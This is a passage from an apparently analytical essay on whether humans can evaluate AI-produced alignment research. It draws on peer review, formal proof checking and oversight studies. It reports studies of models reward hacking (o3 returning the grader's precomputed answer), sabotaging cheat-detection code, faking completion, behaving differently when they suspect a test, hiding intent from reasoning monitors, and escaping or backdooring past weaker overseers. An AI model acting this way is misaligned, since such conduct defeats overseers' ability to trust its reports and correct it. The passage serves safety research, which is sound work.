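Chandna and colleagues call the general risk clearly true in theory, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already misled people in real products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said afterwards that its tests had looked good and that most users who tried the update had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

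*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preferences for agreement in the training data carry over into a model's behaviour. The standard mathematics of RLHF shows why a modest bias can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under that penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

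Suppose a model flatters the user 10% of the time, and flattering answers earn slightly more reward, a difference of 2β, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*², or about 7.4, so the model now flatters 45% of the time. If developers halve β to optimize harder for the same reward, the figure rises to 86%, even though the judges' bias hasn't changed.

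Automatic tests can be gamed as well. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

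These cheats were easy to recognise once someone looked, which supports the optimists' claim that people can recognise flaws once a critic points them out. They also show that a model can understand what the user wants and still do what earns a high score. Better judgement of what the user wanted would not have been enough to prevent the cheating, because the model already knew.

Cheating on tests may also lead to scheming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in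 chats, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks, so a judge who saw only the chats would have thought the training had worked.

The researchers deliberately arranged the conditions that produced this result, and they also found a fairly simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system trained for approval will remain merely careless about the truth.

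A system that recognises a test can pass it without behaving the same way elsewhere. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was in a test and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, but the researchers could not tell from these tests how much.

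### When the opponent is stronger than the overseer

Engels and colleagues' games, in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones, are more directly relevant to scheming because the stronger model was working against its overseer. Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), the formula that chess organisations use.

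Besides the success rates of 52% in debate and 10% in finding backdoors in code, they estimated that an overseer 400 points behind would win 13.5% of the time in a party game about finding a hidden killer, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its company. These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The overseer in debate was the judge, who would win 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so the 52% was hardly more reassuring than the results in the other games. The overseer's chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

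The games differed in how much ability helped each side. In debate and the escape game, stronger opponents were hardly better at beating an overseer, but stronger overseers did better. In the code game, which is most like reviewing a safety proposal, ability helped the opponent much more than the overseer. Stronger opponents won that game more often because more of their backdoors worked, but among backdoors that worked, theirs were no more likely to get past the overseer.

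The exact percentages should not carry much weight. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people. Their measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, so it partly reflects what users like, and developers can train models to be liked. A real schemer could be better at deception than these models, and a real overseer might have more time and better tools.

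If each system helps to build the next, even a much better overseer would face the problem repeatedly. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if any failure were permanent. If the chance of failure in each generation is *p*, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*) generations, which is between six and seven generations when *p* is 10% and about 69 when it is 1%.

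### Evidence that does not come from the work

The counting argument is compatible with using evidence about how a system produced its proposal. One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested training a system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for impressing reviewers. The system would make roughly the same mistakes as human researchers, and judging its work would be about as hard as judging theirs. The participant thought this could still speed up research substantially. But a system that only imitates people may not far exceed what they could do, and the premise matters most for systems that do.

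Developers can also change when or how judges give their ratings. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. If the simulation is accurate, advice that sounds good but turns out badly is less likely to win approval. An accurate simulation of a safety method's consequences would have to include the more powerful system, which nobody has built. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses AI critics in training where AI systems supply the ratings.

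Christiano's former organisation, ARC, wants more direct evidence than the finished proposal can provide. Its researchers are working towards a mathematical description of the algorithms inside a model, which could reveal whether the model's outputs look good "for the right reasons." In principle, developers could use such a description to flag deception and train against it, but none exists yet.

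Training a model against any such flag risks teaching it to hide what the flag detects. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it meant to cheat. The monitor worked well until they also penalised the model for flagged reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

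Developers can keep a check out of training and use it only to decide whether to trust the finished model. But if they discard each model that fails and train another until one passes, they are still selecting for models that pass. Suppose every model they train is unsafe, and the check misses one in ten. There is a better than even chance that one will pass within seven attempts.

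## Whether judging superhuman work needs the concepts behind it

An honest AI system could still write a safety proposal that researchers can't judge, because the proposal might depend on ideas that people haven't had yet. Similarly, a doctor in 1700 couldn't have told whether an accurate modern paper on antibiotics was right, however carefully he read it, because he knew nothing about bacteria.

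This worry combines two premises: work by a system more capable than people may depend on concepts people lack, and nobody can judge such work without those concepts. If both are true, people may be unable to judge some superhuman work.

The doctor is a counterexample to the claim that judging work requires the concepts behind it. He could have learned that the drug worked, without learning why, by giving it to half of his patients with infected wounds and counting the survivors in each half.

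A judge needs to understand the concepts in a claim to know what she is approving. She also needs the concepts that explain why the claim is true only if she can't test it without following the reasoning. If an AI system factored a huge number by a method no mathematician could understand, anyone could still check the factors by multiplying them.

### Judging by results

Chess programs sometimes play moves that grandmasters can't explain, and they now beat people so reliably that matches between the two are pointless, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. A spectator who knows only how a game ends can judge two programs by which one wins more often. If one wins 60 of 100 games, with no draws, that is good evidence that it is stronger, because an evenly matched program would win at least 60 only about 3% of the time.

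She learns much less about any single move, because the winner may have made mistakes that the loser failed to exploit. To judge one strange move, she could have strong programs play on from it many times, then do the same with a more ordinary move from the same position. This works because she can put the pieces back and losing a game does no harm.

Physicists similarly judge theories by their predictions. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree), compared with 0.87 on Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919, and the plates they trusted most gave about 1.98 and 1.61. Someone who couldn't follow Einstein's mathematics could still compare those numbers. But she would be relying on the astronomers' decision to discount the plates from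 another telescope, which gave about 0.93, because they thought the Sun's heat had spoiled its focus. That decision required expertise in telescopes but not in relativity.

Successful predictions also support a theory mainly in conditions like those in which it was tested. Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets extremely well for two centuries, apart from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, before physicists learned where it fails. Similarly, testing a safety method on existing models mainly supports its use on models like them.

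### Kempe's proof

Mathematicians usually can't settle a general claim by testing it, because it covers infinitely many cases. They read the proof instead, so a judge's understanding ought to matter most in mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

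Kempe's method was to set aside a country with at most five neighbours, colour the rest of the map and put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one of them by swapping two colours throughout a connected chain of countries. With five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap was valid on its own, but the first could change the colouring so that the second gave two neighbouring countries the same colour. Heawood produced a map of 25 countries on which the method failed.

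Kempe's readers had every concept they needed to judge his proof, so the episode is better evidence that having the concepts isn't enough than that judging requires concepts people lack. It also supports the optimists' argument about critics, since mathematicians could follow Heawood's example once he showed it to them. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe's argument proved only that five colours are enough.

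A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's argument without using the concept of a map, because he could not have justified making both swaps.

### What mathematicians have confirmed since October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups, produced largely by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean so that a program could check them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about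 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two relied on the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit.

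None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, also argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now. That argument depends on how much of the work they have read. Suppose 400 manuscripts have no formal proof, 40 of them contain a serious error, and experts have read a tenth of the 400 closely. They would have found about four of the errors, which is close to the three withdrawals.

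Experts have probably read only a small part of it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One of the best-known results settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. It was still unchecked in late November, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

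Reading is slow partly because the manuscripts are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Mathematicians also can no longer use bad writing to spot bad work. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, points out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, whereas AI-written proofs look convincing whether or not they are right.

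The clearest success for machine checking came from outside OpenAI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. One person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it.

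Volunteers certified it in a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they report that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. (The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.)

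Alpöge himself does not fully understand the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics." This is a direct counterexample to the claim that judging work requires the concepts behind it, because people have excellent grounds for accepting the proof even though apparently none of them has mastered it.

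### New concepts or just long arguments

These proofs are weaker evidence than they seem for the other premise, that superhuman work depends on concepts people lack. A reader can be unable to follow work because its ideas are new to her or because there is far too much of it. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created.

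OpenAI's October proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound has a similar history. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. If so, the model did work that people could have done, and a patient specialist could probably learn to follow any given part of the proof.

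Witten knows of no comparable head start on the other half of the problem, proving that the theory has no massless particles, and that proof might require new ideas. But so far, the best-documented superhuman results in mathematics look more like enormous extensions of human ideas than like alien ideas. This could change quickly, and Alpöge's 250,000 pages of work with AI may contain concepts that nobody has noticed yet.

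### Whether the checked statement is the right one

As with software specifications, somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what people wanted to prove. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. A mathematician who forgets this can write a statement that looks like her conjecture but means something else.

The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof first checked that it proved the right statement. The hypothesis had already been stated in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined that statement. The volunteers put it in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The experts needed to understand the hypothesis, which fits on a line or two, but not the 17 million lines of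 code.

For the Yang–Mills result, five outside physicists had to judge whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical prose. The public couldn't assess that version at the time because the committee had published only the code.

People can also be wrong about which argument a program has checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It published a paper and a Lean proof that a program had checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean check would therefore have been relying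 on an argument that no program had checked. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

This difficulty is older than AI. In the 1970s, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification of programs would fail in its main purpose because it lacked the social processes through which mathematicians come to trust proofs. They began with the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition, and answered that the mathematician's intuition "is the final authority". The Riemann proof suggests that they were too pessimistic about machine checking, but the proof still needed a social process. Experts had spent years agreeing on definitions, and volunteers spent a day comparing results from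 different checkers.

Not knowing the concepts behind superhuman work could therefore limit a judge less than the original argument suggests. Suppose an AI system invents a property Q and proves that every model with Q will stay under human control. A checker can confirm the proof, so the researcher doesn't need to understand the concepts used only there. But she still needs to understand the concepts in the statement it proves, to find out whether her company's model has Q and whether the formal definition of "under human control" matches what she means by it.

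### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, contains the best-known example of a judge misled by what she can observe. In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. People can't follow what the machinery does, so they use a model to predict what the cameras will show after each possible plan. They choose a plan if the predicted footage shows the diamond still in place.

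A burglar could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the model may have to represent the theft and the picture internally, in which case it contains the information the judge needs. Christiano and his colleagues ask how people could train the model to reveal that information.

The obvious approach is to train a part of the model, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would provide the right answers in cases they could judge with confidence. But two different reporters would do perfectly in this training: one that honestly reports what the model has worked out about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads the person, and in those cases she can't supply the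 correct answer.

The judge understands what it means for a diamond to be in a room, but she doesn't have the facts to tell whether it is there. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the position on the board is enough to determine who has won. Concepts matter in the diamond example because of how the model stores the facts. If its concepts of diamonds and cameras are roughly like people's, an honest translation may be simple to learn. If it predicts the world using very different concepts, the honest translation could be more complicated than an imitation of the judge, and training might be more likely to produce the imitation.

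This thought experiment doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest reporter. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they treated any plausible way for a method to fail as a reason to keep looking. In an ordinary vault, a guard could walk in and touch the diamond, so the example is most worrying for claims that people can't check independently, such as whether a model would behave well once it had far more power.

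### Teaching judges the concepts

If judges need concepts they lack, an AI system might be able to teach them. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025). They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess solely by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones, and kept those that seemed to be absent from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

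Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, with no explanation in words, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others. If studying the moves had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

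The study is only suggestive, because it had so few players and no comparison group who practised without AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had also discarded concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on ideas that people could never learn. But the results are evidence that people can learn at least some superhuman concepts, and can learn them from examples when nobody can put the concept into words.

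Grandmasters may be the easiest possible students, since they needed to learn only a little more than they already knew. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers, who start much further behind, could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the job were split into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. He adds that string theorists might be no better placed to evaluate superhuman string theory.

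Splitting up the work helps only if the pieces need less understanding than the whole. Lean proofs meet this condition. With enough time, online workers could check the Riemann proof by each applying the rules of logic to one line, without knowing what a prime number is. Physicists, however, also have to decide whether a new idea describes the real world and is worth pursuing. A worker given one small part of that question would still need to know what the terms meant. If explaining each unfamiliar term required three more unfamiliar terms, the sixth level of explanation would have 729, although many would repeat.

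String theory is also a hard case because it makes few testable predictions. Carlsmith observes that debates in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when experiments can't settle them. The online workers would do much better at judging a new theory of magnets, because they could see whether the magnets worked. Carlsmith's doubt is about work far beyond human ability, but he expects research at the level of the best human experts, which he wants AI systems to produce first, to be substantially easier to evaluate.

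Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered using AI systems to teach people enough science to understand what the model in the vault has worked out. But they objected that training might produce ways of predicting the world that people couldn't reach by doing science, even with AI help. Teaching also takes time. After working with Claude for about six weeks, Alpöge still hadn't caught up with it, while the researcher might have to judge a new proposal every day.

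The researcher would also have to trust the AI system teaching her. The grandmasters had good reason to think that AlphaZero's ideas were worth learning, because AlphaZero wins. An AI system could teach the researcher a new concept of safety that made its proposal seem obviously right, and she could not use a series of games to test whether the concept was any good.

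## Judging research, and alignment research in particular

Peer review already lets scientists judge new ideas before anyone uses them. A journal or conference asks a few researchers in the field to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. The safety proposal is also research, so the record of peer review is some guide to how well people could judge it.

### Two committees, the same papers

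In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike used peer review as evidence that judging is easier than doing. He estimated that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. Leike thought this was remarkably high, given that writing a paper takes roughly a hundred times as much effort as reviewing it.

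The figure comes from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The organisers chose 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed about 203 (23%) of the 882 papers analysed.

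But two committees that decided at random would also agree most of the time, because both would reject most papers. If each accepted a quarter of the papers, they would both accept about 6% and both reject about 56%, for a total agreement of 62%. The real committees accepted slightly less than a quarter, which raises chance agreement to 65%. The observed 77% is only about a third of the way from 65% to perfect agreement. It is also slightly inflated, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees agreed 73% of the time, compared with 61% by chance.

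Leike also cited 94% agreement on the papers that committees chose to highlight as talks. The committees highlighted only about 3% of papers, so random choices would have produced almost the same figure. One committee highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, but only three were on both lists.

The reviews did contain some information. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Leike claimed only that the noise contained a lot of meaningful signal. Getting some signal from 12 hours' work is good evidence that judging research takes less work than doing it, but much weaker evidence that the judgements are reliable.

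### Whether agreement means the reviewers were right

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first version of this experiment in 2014, with similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) points out that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

A simple model shows that the agreement rate is weak evidence about accuracy. It assumes that every paper is either good or bad, and that the two committees have the same error rates but make unrelated mistakes. Under these assumptions, each row of this table would produce the acceptance and agreement rates seen in 2021.

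| Submissions that are good | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 15% | 42% |
| 20% | 72% | 10% | 63% |
| 30% | 60% | 7% | 80% |
| 40% | 53% | 3% | 93% |

The committees could therefore agree 77% of the time whether their approvals were usually wrong or nearly always right. If the committees also shared some mistakes, as researchers with similar training probably do, their approvals could be even less reliable than the table suggests.

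Cortes and Lawrence checked the reviewers' judgement against an outside measure, the number of citations the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

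Citations measure a paper's influence rather than whether it is correct, and any correlation among accepted papers will tend to be small because the weakest papers are missing. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for someone who mainly wants to avoid approving bad work.

Much of the disagreement was probably about taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Reviewers judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as sound, and they may agree more about soundness. In 2021, what the organisers considered a fatal flaw led them to turn down only four papers that one committee had accepted. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The researcher can ignore whether the safety proposal is interesting, but she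 is worried about fatal flaws that a competent committee could miss.

Research can be hard to judge even for people who have spent months on it, so reviewers' haste isn't the only difficulty. In 2021, authors typically gave their own papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time.

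### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a measurement, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their answers with more experiments. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle whether the work is right, at least before people have to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it.

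Alignment research includes all three. Researchers can try to reduce how often a model flatters its users, which they can measure. They can study why it flatters them, which is ordinary science. Or they can argue about whether a training method would still work on a system far more capable than any that exists today, which is mostly conceptual for now.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science and a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements tend to persist. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI safety, had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano. Yudkowsky said that both were honest and that nobody could work out who was right. Leike similarly conceded in 2022 that the best available measure of progress in conceptual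 alignment work was whether other researchers thought there had been any, and that they largely disagreed.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on when people have to judge it. AI debate was a conceptual proposal in 2018, when language models were too weak for researchers to test it, but researchers have since done so. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions.

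One objection is that empirical research depends on conceptual judgement too. An experiment may show that a model told the truth in 10,000 tests, but someone has to decide what this implies about how it will behave with more power. Carlsmith replies that biologists and physicists also interpret their results, and that competing interpretations often lead to different, testable predictions. He adds that such tests might become very expensive, for example if they required training many large models from scratch.

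The reply works when the interpretations disagree about something people can safely observe. In the guarded diamond example, however, no experiment that people can check would distinguish the honest reporter from the one that imitates human judgement.

The safety proposal contains work of all three kinds. The researcher can check the code and the scores on smaller models, repeat the experiments and test other explanations for the results. But the claim that the method will also work on a much more powerful system rests mostly on argument.

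Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence into an assessment of risk is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could make this assessment for the first AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, without needing AI to do large amounts of conceptual work. His plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For instance, thousands of automated researchers could test different forms of debate, or study how well behaviour in checked tasks predicts behaviour in unchecked ones.

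### How an assessment can go wrong without deception

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about that final assessment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

They consider a plan in which each AI system helps to study its successor. Before releasing the successor, the company needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. The estimate has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring. If the company releases 100 systems that each have an estimated 1% risk, about one should turn out to be scheming.

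Producing this estimate involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. Some are easy to judge. For example, people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An important one is deciding what to infer from a test about a system's alignment. Researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as its honesty in tests or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from these results about what the powerful system would do if it had that chance.

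If people make systematic mistakes in such judgements, AI systems trained on their ratings will learn the same mistakes, and the same people are unlikely to notice them when they review the work. Training for approval makes this worse by favouring errors that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system doing research that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer might notice the file name, but models can pick up much subtler clues.

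The assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper is right about its own results. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its next system is scheming, and then receives ten papers with reassuring results. Each result was certain to occur if the system is not scheming, and had a one in three chance of occurring if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about one in 236,000.

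But the ten papers might all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the results would look reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers share theories too, so the problem is not unique to AI. But Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse for AI because copies of one model share their training and habits of thought, and because they can produce far more papers than people could check for hidden connections.

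In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. In alignment, the result that exposes the mistake may be a catastrophe caused by the released system. The last step of the argument is therefore that people and their AI researchers have to get these judgements right the first time.

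This is a convincing account of what could happen, but it is less clear how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written alignment research, or compare this with the rate for research by humans.

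### Replies to the argument

One reader of the paper thought it overestimated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people will notice that some AI-written research is bad and will trust all of it less because they can't tell which parts are bad. A million AI papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main harm is that effort is wasted and decision-makers' beliefs change little.

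This is a reasonable prediction about careful people, but trusting each paper less isn't enough when the papers share an assumption. In the example above, suppose the company treats each result as only 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe, instead of three times. It would still put the chance of scheming at about 0.4%, well below the correct 2.4%, and the error would grow with every new paper. The company has to know which assumption the papers share and discount that.

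Another reply came from an engineer who works on testing physical systems such as robots. Engineers in that field list the situations a system might face, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds of situation they forgot to list. This lets them measure part of what would otherwise be a vague judgement about how thorough the tests were. The engineer accepted that this method doesn't show whether the tests are relevant to alignment, and that it doesn't address shared assumptions. But it would probably reduce the number of judgements people have to make unaided.

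In an earlier exchange on the same problem, a defender of automation suggested that most of the small judgement calls in a research project may not matter much. The defender also expected that people would still evaluate the important results for a period, and could correct mistakes the models share by changing the models' instructions. That would help with mistakes people can recognise, but not with those that people share with the models, which worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

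Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, but they all think that AI systems can do much of the experimental work and that assembling the final assessment takes judgement that experiments can't fully replace. Carlsmith is hopeful partly because people might assemble the assessment themselves. Bowkis and colleagues take only limited comfort from this, because people are bad at it too and would be working from a mass of evidence that AI systems had produced.

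### Results that are unsafe to test

Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the institute's paper, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why the feedback in alignment research is so poor. Researchers often have to choose between a direct test and a safe one. For example, they can test a new drug directly on a patient, who may die, or safely on cells in a dish, which may not respond as a patient would.

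Griffin argues that this choice is much easier in research on making AI more capable. A company may find it hard to judge a research idea by reading it, but it can try the idea and see whether the model scores better. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document on company culture, might eventually affect profits. The direct test for alignment would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify".

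This weakens a point that Carlsmith finds reassuring. He expects AI companies to work hard to evaluate AI work in biology, business and their own capabilities research, because they can't sell or use the work otherwise, and he hopes that alignment researchers can borrow the methods. But if those methods depend on trying things and measuring the outcome, alignment researchers may be unable to use them where they most need them. AI could then speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Griffin worries that people might run out of time even if the alignment problem is solvable.

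Drug companies deal with the same trade-off by testing in stages, each slightly closer to ordinary use than the last. AI companies can similarly test a safety method on a series of increasingly capable models. This helps if the method's failures become visible while they are still small. It helps much less if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed at behaving badly, because then every stage before the last would look reassuring. Griffin says the prospects for automated alignment research depend on whether people can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct.

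### Automated researchers on problems with a score

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested the same AI model on measurable and open-ended research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately chose problems that existing tests can measure. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and complying with requests designed to bypass a model's safety training.

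For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small open model and shared their results. Each method was used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method closed. Results were averaged across the tests in a way that made the overall score zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

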